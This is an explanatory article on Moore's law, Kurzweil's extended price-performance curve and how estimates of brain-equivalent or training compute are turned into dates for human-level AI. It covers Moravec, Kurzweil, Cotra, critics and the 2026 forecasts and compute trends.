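# Extended Moore's Law and the argument that growing computing power will soon produce capable AI

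## What Extended Moore's Law claims

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which the engineer Gordon Moore put at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. Extended Moore's Law is the broader claim that computing power keeps growing exponentially across successive technologies, whatever happens to transistors, and that this growth leads to progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Many forecasts that machines will soon match human intelligence depend on this broader claim. Decades of chip development support Moore's law, but the extended version has several parts, and evidence for one part is not automatically evidence for the rest.

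### Moore's observation and its revision

In 1965 Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that holds many electronic components, most of them transistors, which act as tiny switches. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and packaging. Past a certain point, too many chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, estimated that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

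Moore based his forecast on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. In *Gordon E. Moore*, an interview of September 1997, the journalist Gibbs asked whether he had honestly believed the forecast. Moore replied that he had no feeling for how precise it was. His argument that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap hadn't depended on that precision.

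The forecast held anyway. By 1975 Moore was at Intel, the chipmaker he had co-founded, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, showed that the steady growth was the product of three separate trends. Doubling every year since the first planar transistor of 1959 gives an increase of about 65,000-fold. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning that designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on gaps between components. He thought this third trend was near its end, with at most another factor of four to come, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. That is roughly the rate the other two trends had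 produced, since a 640-fold increase over sixteen years is a doubling about every 21 months.

According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, the Intel executive David House proposed the often-quoted figure of 18 months, for the overall performance of chips. Performance rose faster than the component count because clock speeds were rising too. "I never said 18 months", Moore told Gibbs. The wording in Intel's *Press Kit* is a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

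Moore also told Gibbs that the law had become, in one respect, a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chipmakers knew they had to keep up with it to stay competitive, so they funded the research needed to do so, which he estimated at $20 to $30 billion a year across the industry. The trend resulted from the work of many engineers and a great deal of money, so extending it into the future assumes that the work and the funding will continue.

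### Kurzweil's longer curve

The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil measured price-performance over a much longer period. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Unlike a transistor count, this measure applies to machines that have no transistors. His series begins with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census and runs through the relay machines and vacuum-tube computers of the mid-century to computers built from separate transistors and then from integrated circuits. On this plot, Moore's law is the fifth of five "paradigms", Kurzweil's word for a basic approach to building computers.

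The growth was also speeding up. Kurzweil found a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. According to the formula he fitted to the data, $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000.

Kurzweil argued that the curve should continue because new technologies keep replacing old ones. Each technology follows an S-shaped path, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off when engineers have exhausted its potential. Another technology then takes over, and the successive S-curves together form one long exponential. Kurzweil expected Moore's law itself to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional chips to come next. He named carbon nanotubes and optical, DNA and quantum computing among the other possible successors. The extended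 curve requires only that some successor arrive each time, and the evidence for this is that one had arrived four times before.

Kurzweil also offered a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a unit of money buys and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, because better knowledge makes better machines, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, because better machines help engineers learn. Then *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself increases over time, which is how he explained the upward bend in his data. The result depends on the second assumption, which is open to doubt. The model does not allow for ideas getting harder to find, but Moore told Gibbs that advances which engineers once made "relatively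 casually" now took teams of PhDs.

Some of the confusion about what Moore's law covers comes from Kurzweil's usage. Kurzweil (2001), in *Turing's Prophecy*, a talk he first gave in 1995, applied the name "Moore's law" to the entire curve since 1890, with a doubling time of 18 months. He also reported that Moore had revised his figure from 24 months to 18, but Moore had revised it from 12 to 24. By the 2001 essay Kurzweil was keeping the two curves apart, but many people still don't. *Moore's Law, past and future*, a Soft Machines blog post on the history of the idea, lists among the current senses of "Moore's law" a loose one meaning accelerating technological change in general. That sense underlies talk of a coming "singularity", a point at which machines more intelligent than people drive change too fast for anyone to follow.

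### Four measures of computing power

"Computing power" can mean at least four things, and an argument that slides from one to another will go wrong.

| Quantity | What it counts | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Components on one piece of silicon | Smaller components, larger chips |
| Price-performance | Calculations per second for a fixed sum | Faster or cheaper chips, better computer design |
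| The largest machine in existence | Calculations per second of that machine | Better price-performance, a bigger budget |
| Training compute of one AI model | Total calculations that went into building it | A larger machine, a longer run |

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. A machine that performs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second and runs at full speed for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Running it for 200 days doubles the training compute without any improvement in the chips.

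The other quantities also diverge. Kurzweil reckoned in 2001 that doubling the transistors on a chip also doubled its speed, for a fourfold gain overall. Within a few years, transistor counts were still rising, but clock speeds had levelled off because chips could not shed the extra heat. He also expected the largest supercomputers to reach any given capacity about a decade before personal computers did, a gap due entirely to how much the owner spends.

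These measures can diverge widely. Suppose that transistors per chip double every two years while the training compute of the leading AI models grows fivefold every year. After ten years, the transistor count has grown by a factor of 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, and training compute by a factor of 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million. On these numbers, Moore's law in its original sense explains only a factor of 32 of the growth in training compute. The remaining factor of about 305,000 must come from specialised chips, more of them, longer training runs and, above all, more money. This also weakens the argument that AI will stall as soon as transistors stop shrinking, because training compute can keep growing for as long as somebody is willing to pay for it.

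### Where AI uses the computing power

Most recent AI is based on deep learning, which uses neural networks. A neural network consists of many layers of simple arithmetical units, and each connection between units has an adjustable number called a weight. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process an enormous number of times, and the resulting network detects statistical patterns. Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, attributes deep learning's success largely to the fact that very large datasets, and the computing power to process them, became available.

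A large language model (LLM) is a neural network of this kind that learns to predict text, one word or fragment of a word at a time, and that its developers then adapt to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nearly all the computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI developers rely on graphics processors (GPUs) optimised for this operation. As a rule of thumb, learning from one fragment of text takes about six FLOP per weight, and producing one takes about two. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute, and then about 200 billion FLOP for each fragment it writes. Training happens once, but the compute for writing, called inference compute, is needed every time someone uses the model.

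### The argument in four premises

People usually invoke the link between computing power and AI in passing, when replying to someone who has pointed out a failing. Duguid, in *Suchman and Situated Action*, describes how enthusiasts answered complaints about disappointing machines by saying that the machines would improve and that Moore's law suggested how. Memex's *Blind faith in Moore's Law sometimes leads to dead ends* describes the same reply within AI, a promise that future computing power will solve whatever today's systems cannot. The post concedes that this sometimes turns out to be true. The entry on the Alignment Forum notes that people often cite Moore's law as a reason to expect artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do.

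Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Computing power will keep growing exponentially.
2. The capability of AI systems rises with computing power.
3. The capability that AI systems gain in this way includes everything that human intelligence consists of, social understanding among it.
4. The amount of computing power that human-level AI requires is close enough for growth to reach it soon.

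If all four premises are true, human-level AI is near, but any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Computing power could grow exponentially for decades and still be less than human-level AI requires. Machines could also keep improving at chess, translation and mathematical proof without ever acquiring some other human ability. The argument also works only if "computing power" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. The long historical record behind premise 1 is mostly of transistor counts and price-performance, whereas for deep learning, the term in premise 2 means the compute used to train and run a model.

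In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and said that the software of intelligence mattered even more. He expected to get that software mainly by scanning the human brain in fine detail, with exponentially improving scanners, and copying its design. His idea of human-level ability included music and art, creativity, moving about in the physical world, and responding appropriately to emotion. He accepted this strong form of premise 3 because he thought engineers could copy all of these abilities from the brain.

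The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the argument fails at this point. He is a research professor at Cardiff University who studies scientific communities, especially the physicists who search for gravitational waves. Collins (2018), in *Artifictional Intelligence*, devotes a chapter to Kurzweil's account of the brain, and a British Psychological Society review, *Computer says* (BPS, 2018), calls Kurzweil his "chosen foil". In an interview with Richards, also titled *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins said that his book was about the success of deep learning and that he was ready to accept, for the sake of argument, Kurzweil's model of the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers.

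Collins denies that a copy of one brain, however fast it runs, would have human intelligence. "It's human society that is the locus of human intelligence", he told Richards. Social understanding, as he uses the term, is the ability to judge what words and acts mean in a particular social setting, as a fluent member of the group does, and he holds that people get this ability from the group. He is therefore objecting to premise 3, and his objection would be just as strong if computing power doubled every month. It doesn't rule out machines that reach human-level intelligence some other way. He told Richards that a breakthrough was unlikely until AI researchers understood that their problem was to make "social machines".

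## How growth in computing power is turned into a date for human-level AI

Putting a year on premise 4 takes three numbers: the computing power that human-level AI requires, the amount available now, and the yearly growth factor. If growth is exponential, the rest is one line of arithmetic:

years = ln(required / current) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Suppose that training a leading model takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and that a human-level model would take 10<sup>30</sup>, which is 2,000 times as much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the wait is ln(2,000) / ln(5), or 7.60 / 1.61, about 4.7 years. If it only doubles every two years, the yearly factor is 1.41 and the wait is about 22 years. A higher requirement stretches both figures:

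| Training compute required | Years at fivefold yearly growth | Years at a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP | 4.7 | 22 |
| 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP | 12 | 55 |

All four answers use the same formula and starting point. Each further factor of ten in the compute requirement adds 1.4 years at the fast growth rate and 6.6 years at the slow one, so an error in the requirement changes the date fairly little if growth is fast and stays fast. That is a big assumption, since reaching 10<sup>35</sup> in twelve years means multiplying training compute by 200 million.

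### Moravec's retina

The Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina. The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue in the eye, and biologists understand its function well enough to compare it with a computer program. By his account, about a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second, for a total of ten million detections a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so the retina does the work of a computer running a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or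 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power in two ways. First, he compared it with IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction and a thirtieth is simply the number that makes the two estimates agree. Second, he compared memory. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections, the brain stores 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte per MIPS, so this also implies about 100 million MIPS, but the figure of one byte per connection is itself a guess.

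Moravec thought human-level machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his requirement of 100 million MIPS, but he saw no reason for anyone to tie up a $20 million machine to do what any person can do. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. *Rise of the Robots* takes as its benchmark a $1,600 laptop that managed a little over 500 MIPS. Going from 500 to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would be complete in about 2016 at the fastest of his three rates, 2024 at the middle one and 2033 at the slowest; his own forecast was the 2020s.

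### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil used the same method with a higher estimate of the computing power required. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. He repeated the figure in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about twenty years.

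By 2005 he had two figures. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the brain at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second if a machine only has to reproduce what each region does, and at 10<sup>19</sup> if it has to simulate every neuron and connection in detail. He used the lower one. The appendix also contains the curve from which he read his dates. If *S* is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys and *t* is the time since 1900 in centuries, then

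log<sub>10</sub> *S* = 6 × 3.4<sup>*t*</sup> − 11

The doubling time keeps shrinking, as in his 2001 essay. *S* reaches 10<sup>16</sup>, one human brain for $1,000, around 2023 and 10<sup>26</sup>, enough for ten billion brains, around 2049. The choice between his two brain figures hardly matters on such a steep curve, because *S* reaches 10<sup>19</sup> by about 2031.

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, some years after the hardware, to leave time for the software. His criterion was a computer passing a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and cannot tell the machine from a person. As AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he expected the software to be ready because the resolution of brain scanners and the volume of brain data were each doubling about once a year. AI Impacts points out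 that he never compared this progress with hardware progress or measured it in years. Even if the progress is exponential, the software could still arrive later than he predicted.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity has a different basis. According to AI Impacts, he expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines would match the computing power of all living human brains combined. He placed the singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when a year's new machines would be a billion times more powerful than all human brains. The date depends on that multiple, but AI Impacts could find no reason for choosing a billion, and there doesn't seem to be one.

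Kurzweil has kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, while lowering his estimate of the computing power required. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) describes the singularity as people merging with AI and extending their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. In Science Friday's interview *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that he had used his price-performance chart for most of his predictions and had figured on needing "about a trillion calculations per second". If he meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of his chart, then $1,000 has to buy 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, a tenth of the 2005 requirement. If he meant a trillion in total, the requirement is one ten-thousandth of the 2005 figure.

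### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing speed needed to run a human-level AI. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the total computation needed to train one. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is about "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

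An anchor is a quantity in biology that might indicate how much training compute such a system needs. The lowest is the compute a brain uses in one human lifetime of learning. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The highest is the compute evolution used to produce the human brain. If about 10<sup>21</sup> creatures have been alive at any one time, with nervous systems averaging 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP a second, the total over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. These two anchors are 17 powers of ten apart. By the formula above, compute would reach the highest anchor 24 years after the lowest if it grew fivefold a year, and 113 years after if it doubled every two years.

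Cotra put most of her weight on anchors between the two. Three of them start from a neural network that runs at roughly the speed of a brain and use scaling laws, fitted formulas for how models improve with size and data, to estimate how many examples it must learn from. The main unknown is how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback takes about a second for predicting the next word, but might take months for running a company. If it takes a thousand times longer for each example, training needs a thousand times more compute. Nobody knew which kind of training would be necessary, so she spread her probabilities over all of them.

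She also split growth into parts. Computing power per dollar would double about every two and a half years, better algorithms would halve the computing power needed about every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run would keep doubling about every two years until it reached about 1% of a large country's yearly output. With two and a half years for algorithms, these rates combine to 1.3 doublings a year, which closes a 2,000-fold gap in about eight years, compared with 27 for cheaper hardware alone. She estimated about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. Two years later she moved the median date to 2040 because she had lowered her bar for "transformative" and come to think that less compute-intensive kinds of training might be enough, rather than because of any new measurement of the brain.

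### Why estimates of the brain disagree

Moravec's own estimates depend heavily on small choices. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounted that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. In the 1980s he started from the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10<sup>13</sup>. For the 1998 figure he again started from the retina but scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain are much larger than those in the retina, and got 10<sup>14</sup>. The last two estimates use the same animal's retina and the same computer programs, but differ tenfold.

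Other researchers made much higher estimates. According to Grace (2015), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second. Dettmers (2015) compared a single neuron to an entire convolutional network, a kind of neural network that recognises images, and concluded from the resulting estimate that a singularity is unlikely this century. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the methods for Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> was enough, and put the chance that the true figure was above 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%. Kurzweil's detailed 10<sup>19</sup> is almost 17 doublings above Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup>, a difference of about 33 years if computing power doubles every two years.

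Part of the disagreement is about what the machine has to copy. Moravec admitted that his figure allowed only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate one. He was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that do the same job as a thousand neurons together. This works for the retina because programmers know what it does and have written programs that do the same. They don't know this for most of the brain, so multiplying the retina's figure by 100,000 assumes that the rest of the brain needs as little computing per neuron as edge detection. A detailed simulation avoids that assumption, but most of its calculations may model chemistry that has no bearing on thought.

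### A fast enough machine without the right program

Even an exact figure for the brain's computing power would only give the speed at which some program could do what a brain does, and researchers would still have to find that program. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought slow computers had held AI back. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because research budgets shrank as computers got cheaper. When the power available to researchers began to double every year, programs soon read text, recognised speech and steered vehicles across the country.

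Neither McCarthy's view nor Moravec's has held up well. McCarthy's computers were far too slow for anything resembling today's systems. IBM's BlueGene/L supercomputer passed Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> in 2005, but no human-level AI followed, because nobody knew what to run on such machines. Moravec had predicted that their owners would use them for physics, however, so the $1,000 computer is a better test of his forecast. He also allowed extra time after computers of that speed became cheap. *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots with brains that fast would start to rival human intelligence, two decades after he expected the hardware to be cheap.

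Training requires even more computing power. A machine that only matched the brain's speed would need about thirty years to do as much calculation as a person does while growing up. To do it in 100 days, it would have to be over a hundred times faster. Moravec expected factories to train robot minds on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the ones inside the robots, then copy the result into every unit. Companies now build and distribute large language models in quite a similar way.

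If nobody yet knows how to write the program, then the date when computing power reaches the estimated requirement is only the earliest possible date for human-level AI, and only if the estimate is right. An essay from the Foresight Institute describes one possibility, that somebody finds the "secret sauce" of AI when the processing power to run a human mind is already cheap and plentiful. Progress would then be sudden, and nobody could predict its timing from a chart of computing power.

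Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a more basic objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that engineers will not build AI the way evolution built brains, so the computation that biology used is very weak evidence of how much their methods will need, whether more or less. Cotra addressed this problem by using many anchors and wide ranges, which protects a forecast from false precision. But the middle date then depends largely on how much weight the forecaster gives each anchor, and those weights cannot be derived from biology.

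### How the early forecasts fared

Some early forecasts were based on little more than recent success. In the 1995 talk, Kurzweil recalled that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose program had proved theorems in logic, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon later expected that by 1985 machines would do any work a man can do. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter on Kurzweil and his forerunners, reports that the British mathematician I. J. Good thought a machine able to design a better machine was likely by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, and that in 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years.

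Moravec's hardware forecast did much better. On Kurzweil's chart, the best computers of 2023 delivered 135 billion calculations a second per dollar, so $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10<sup>14</sup>, slightly more than Moravec had specified, in the decade he had named. He had lost some confidence by then. Grace quotes him as saying in 2009 that cost reductions had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which was less accurate than his first forecast.

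The same data contradict Kurzweil's hardware forecast. His 2005 curve has $1,000 buying 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second around 2023, and a list of his milestones in Computerwoche has it by 2020. The actual figure for 2023 was about a seventieth of that, or a fiftieth after allowing for inflation since 2005. The curve implied that price-performance would improve about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. His 2024 book reports an improvement of about 11,200-fold, but still says that "we have kept on schedule". That improvement is very fast, a doubling every sixteen months, but in 2001 he had put the doubling time at one year and expected it to keep shrinking. At sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain around 2030 or 2031, after the date for the human-level AI that it was supposed to make possible.

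The software also came from a different source than Kurzweil expected. Computerwoche's list includes computers simulating the entire human brain by 2025, which nobody has done, and large language models were developed without brain scans. If machines do reach human level by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the year but wrong about the price of the hardware and the source of the software, so his date would be an impressive guess but rather poor evidence for his method.

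Cotra's lowest anchor, her estimate of the computation in one human lifetime of learning, has also been partly tested. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP uses 500 times that amount. Unless today's models already count as transformative, artificial training is much less efficient than a child's learning, or it lacks something that a child has. Cotra expected this and gave the anchor little weight.

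Moravec also predicted the order in which computers would match human abilities. He pictured these abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about the middle of this century. Fluent conversation came much earlier than this picture suggests, well before robots with reliable hands, though Collins disputes whether it amounts to social interaction. Moravec assumed that the same growth in computing power would eventually produce all of these abilities, which is premise 3.

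### Forecasts in 2026

Current forecasts differ by about twenty years, and part of the reason is that they are about different things.

| Forecast | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (November 2025) | AGI | Around 2030, with much uncertainty |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 |
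| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (June 2026) | AGI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (June 2026) | The same | 2047 |

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, still forecasts from trends, and compute is one of the inputs to its model. The group most closely models the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire programming staff of a leading AI company. To judge how near that is, it mainly extrapolates the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

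This applies the crossing-date formula to task length, and the required length is still a guess. Starting from 16-hour tasks, AI would at that rate reach tasks that take a working month (about 160 hours) in 13 to 15 months, and tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) in 28 to 31 months. Nobody can say with confidence which of these lengths, if either, would be enough for AI to replace a team of programmers.

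The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts along with "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a demanding target, AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates in the table are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

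On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, each question about human-level AI has a fixed list of tests. The weaker version combines a Turing test, a set of ambiguous sentences, a mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger version includes a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, and the assembly of a model car. A system could therefore do the work of most office professions and still fail the stronger version because it can't assemble the car.

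The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures are medians of many people's judgements. Some of those people no doubt reason from computing power, but the medians aren't calculated from it, so slower growth in compute would change them only if forecasters changed their minds. The targets also differ in how much social understanding they require. An automated coder could probably manage without much, but the institute's target seems to require a great deal because it includes professions such as psychotherapy and diplomacy. Kurzweil's definition is broader than any of these. In an interview quoted by ZME Science, he defined AGI as AI that can do everything any human can do, only better, and then allowed a few extra years for Oscar-winning screenplays and new philosophical insights.

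## Whether computing power keeps growing

Premise 1 depends on a historical record that is less smooth than it looks on a chart. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi compared the popular versions of the law with figures for real chips and computers and concluded that none had ever been accurate.

According to the Intel figures Tuomi used, the company's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is a doubling about every two years, as Moore predicted in 1975, but the pace was very uneven. Tuomi found a doubling about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Over ten years, the fastest of these rates gives a 44-fold increase and the slowest less than fivefold. The count then rose sharply around 2000, mostly because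 Intel had started putting fast memory on the same chip as the processor. Two versions of its Celeron processor, released a couple of months apart in 1998, had 7.5 million and 19 million transistors, and the extra transistors were memory.

The dates on such charts also depend on which milestone is used. A 16-kilobit memory chip is dated to 1976 by when it was first available, but to 1983 by the volume shipped. Even Moore's forecast for 1975 was judged a success somewhat generously. The chip he used as his example has about 32,000 components on his own graph, half the number he had predicted, and Intel soon stopped making it.

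Tuomi also looked at prices, which are closer to what Kurzweil measured. Adjusted for quality, the price of a desktop computer halved about every 50 months from 1976 to 1989, every 28 months in the early 1990s and every 24 months in the late 1990s. Another method gave 53 months for the late 1990s. None is close to the 18 months usually quoted, or to the one-year doubling Kurzweil claimed in 2001.

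Kurzweil's version of the curve escapes some of this criticism. He counted raw calculations per dollar, whereas the price indexes cover a whole computer, including the screen and keyboard, which never improved as fast as processors. Irregular steps within a decade also matter less to a claim about a century, and most of Tuomi's price figures do show the decline speeding up, as Kurzweil said. But Tuomi is right that the doubling time depends heavily on what one counts and when, so nobody can safely use the rate from one measure to forecast another. Tuomi's account of why growth continued is also less reassuring than Kurzweil's. He wrote that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter," and that the chip industry kept growing because a new market appeared each time it ran short of customers, first calculators, then larger computers, then the IBM PC, then the internet.

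### How parallel chips took over

Growth in computing power requires more than better chips. The memory, connections, cooling and software around a chip must improve too, or the chip sits idle. Enough people must also buy the machines. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so each new generation of chips needs a much bigger market to pay for the factory.

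Until the early 2000s, transistors got faster as they got smaller, thanks to Dennard scaling, a method that Robert Dennard and his team at IBM described in 1974. Shrinking a transistor to 0.7 times its length and width halves its area. If the voltage falls in the same proportion, the transistor uses half as much power and switches about 1.4 times as fast. Twice as many transistors then fit on each square millimetre, and together they give off no more heat than before. Dennard scaling broke down because very small transistors leak current even when switched off, and the leakage produced more heat than the method allowed for. Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz.

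Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on each chip and running them side by side. For ordinary programs this helps less than it might seem. If a fraction *p* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* processors speed up the program by a factor of

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*) / *n*)

By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, a thousand processors finish the job only about ten times sooner than one. The gain is much larger if the job grows with the machine. When each of the thousand processors does the parallel part on its own share of a larger dataset, the machine gets through about 900 times as much work as one processor would in the same time.

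Neural networks benefit from parallel processing because a chip can calculate many entries in their grids of numbers at once. AI developers could therefore keep adding processors after individual processors had stopped getting much faster. This made the end of Dennard scaling a much smaller problem for deep learning than for people who wanted their old programs to speed up without being rewritten, for whom it was serious.

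### The break from Moore's law

The computing power used to train AI systems began growing faster around 2010. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected estimates for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards. From late 2015, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, large companies also began to train some models with far more compute than other models of the time. Compute for this group doubled about every ten months. The samples are small, with 19 systems before 2010 and 16 in the large-scale group, and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the largest models form a separate trend.

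Earlier studies found very different growth rates. One found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while another found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Part of the difference comes from AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, which used so much compute in 2017 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much. Including AlphaGo Zero makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, leaves it out of its trend because most of the compute went into simulating games.

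Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, which came out in 2025 and used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. There seems to be no public compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. At fivefold growth, the largest run of 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but outsiders can't check whether any run did.

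### How much of the growth is money

For an earlier period, starting in 2018, Epoch AI separated the growth in training compute into faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. Compounding Epoch AI's yearly rates over five years shows how much their contributions differ.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 5.6 |
| More chips | 1.69 | 13.8 |
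| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 8.4 |
| All three together | 3.65 | 644 |

The combined rate is a little below the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models lack data on different factors. Since the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated on a logarithmic scale. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth, more chips for two fifths, and longer runs for a third.

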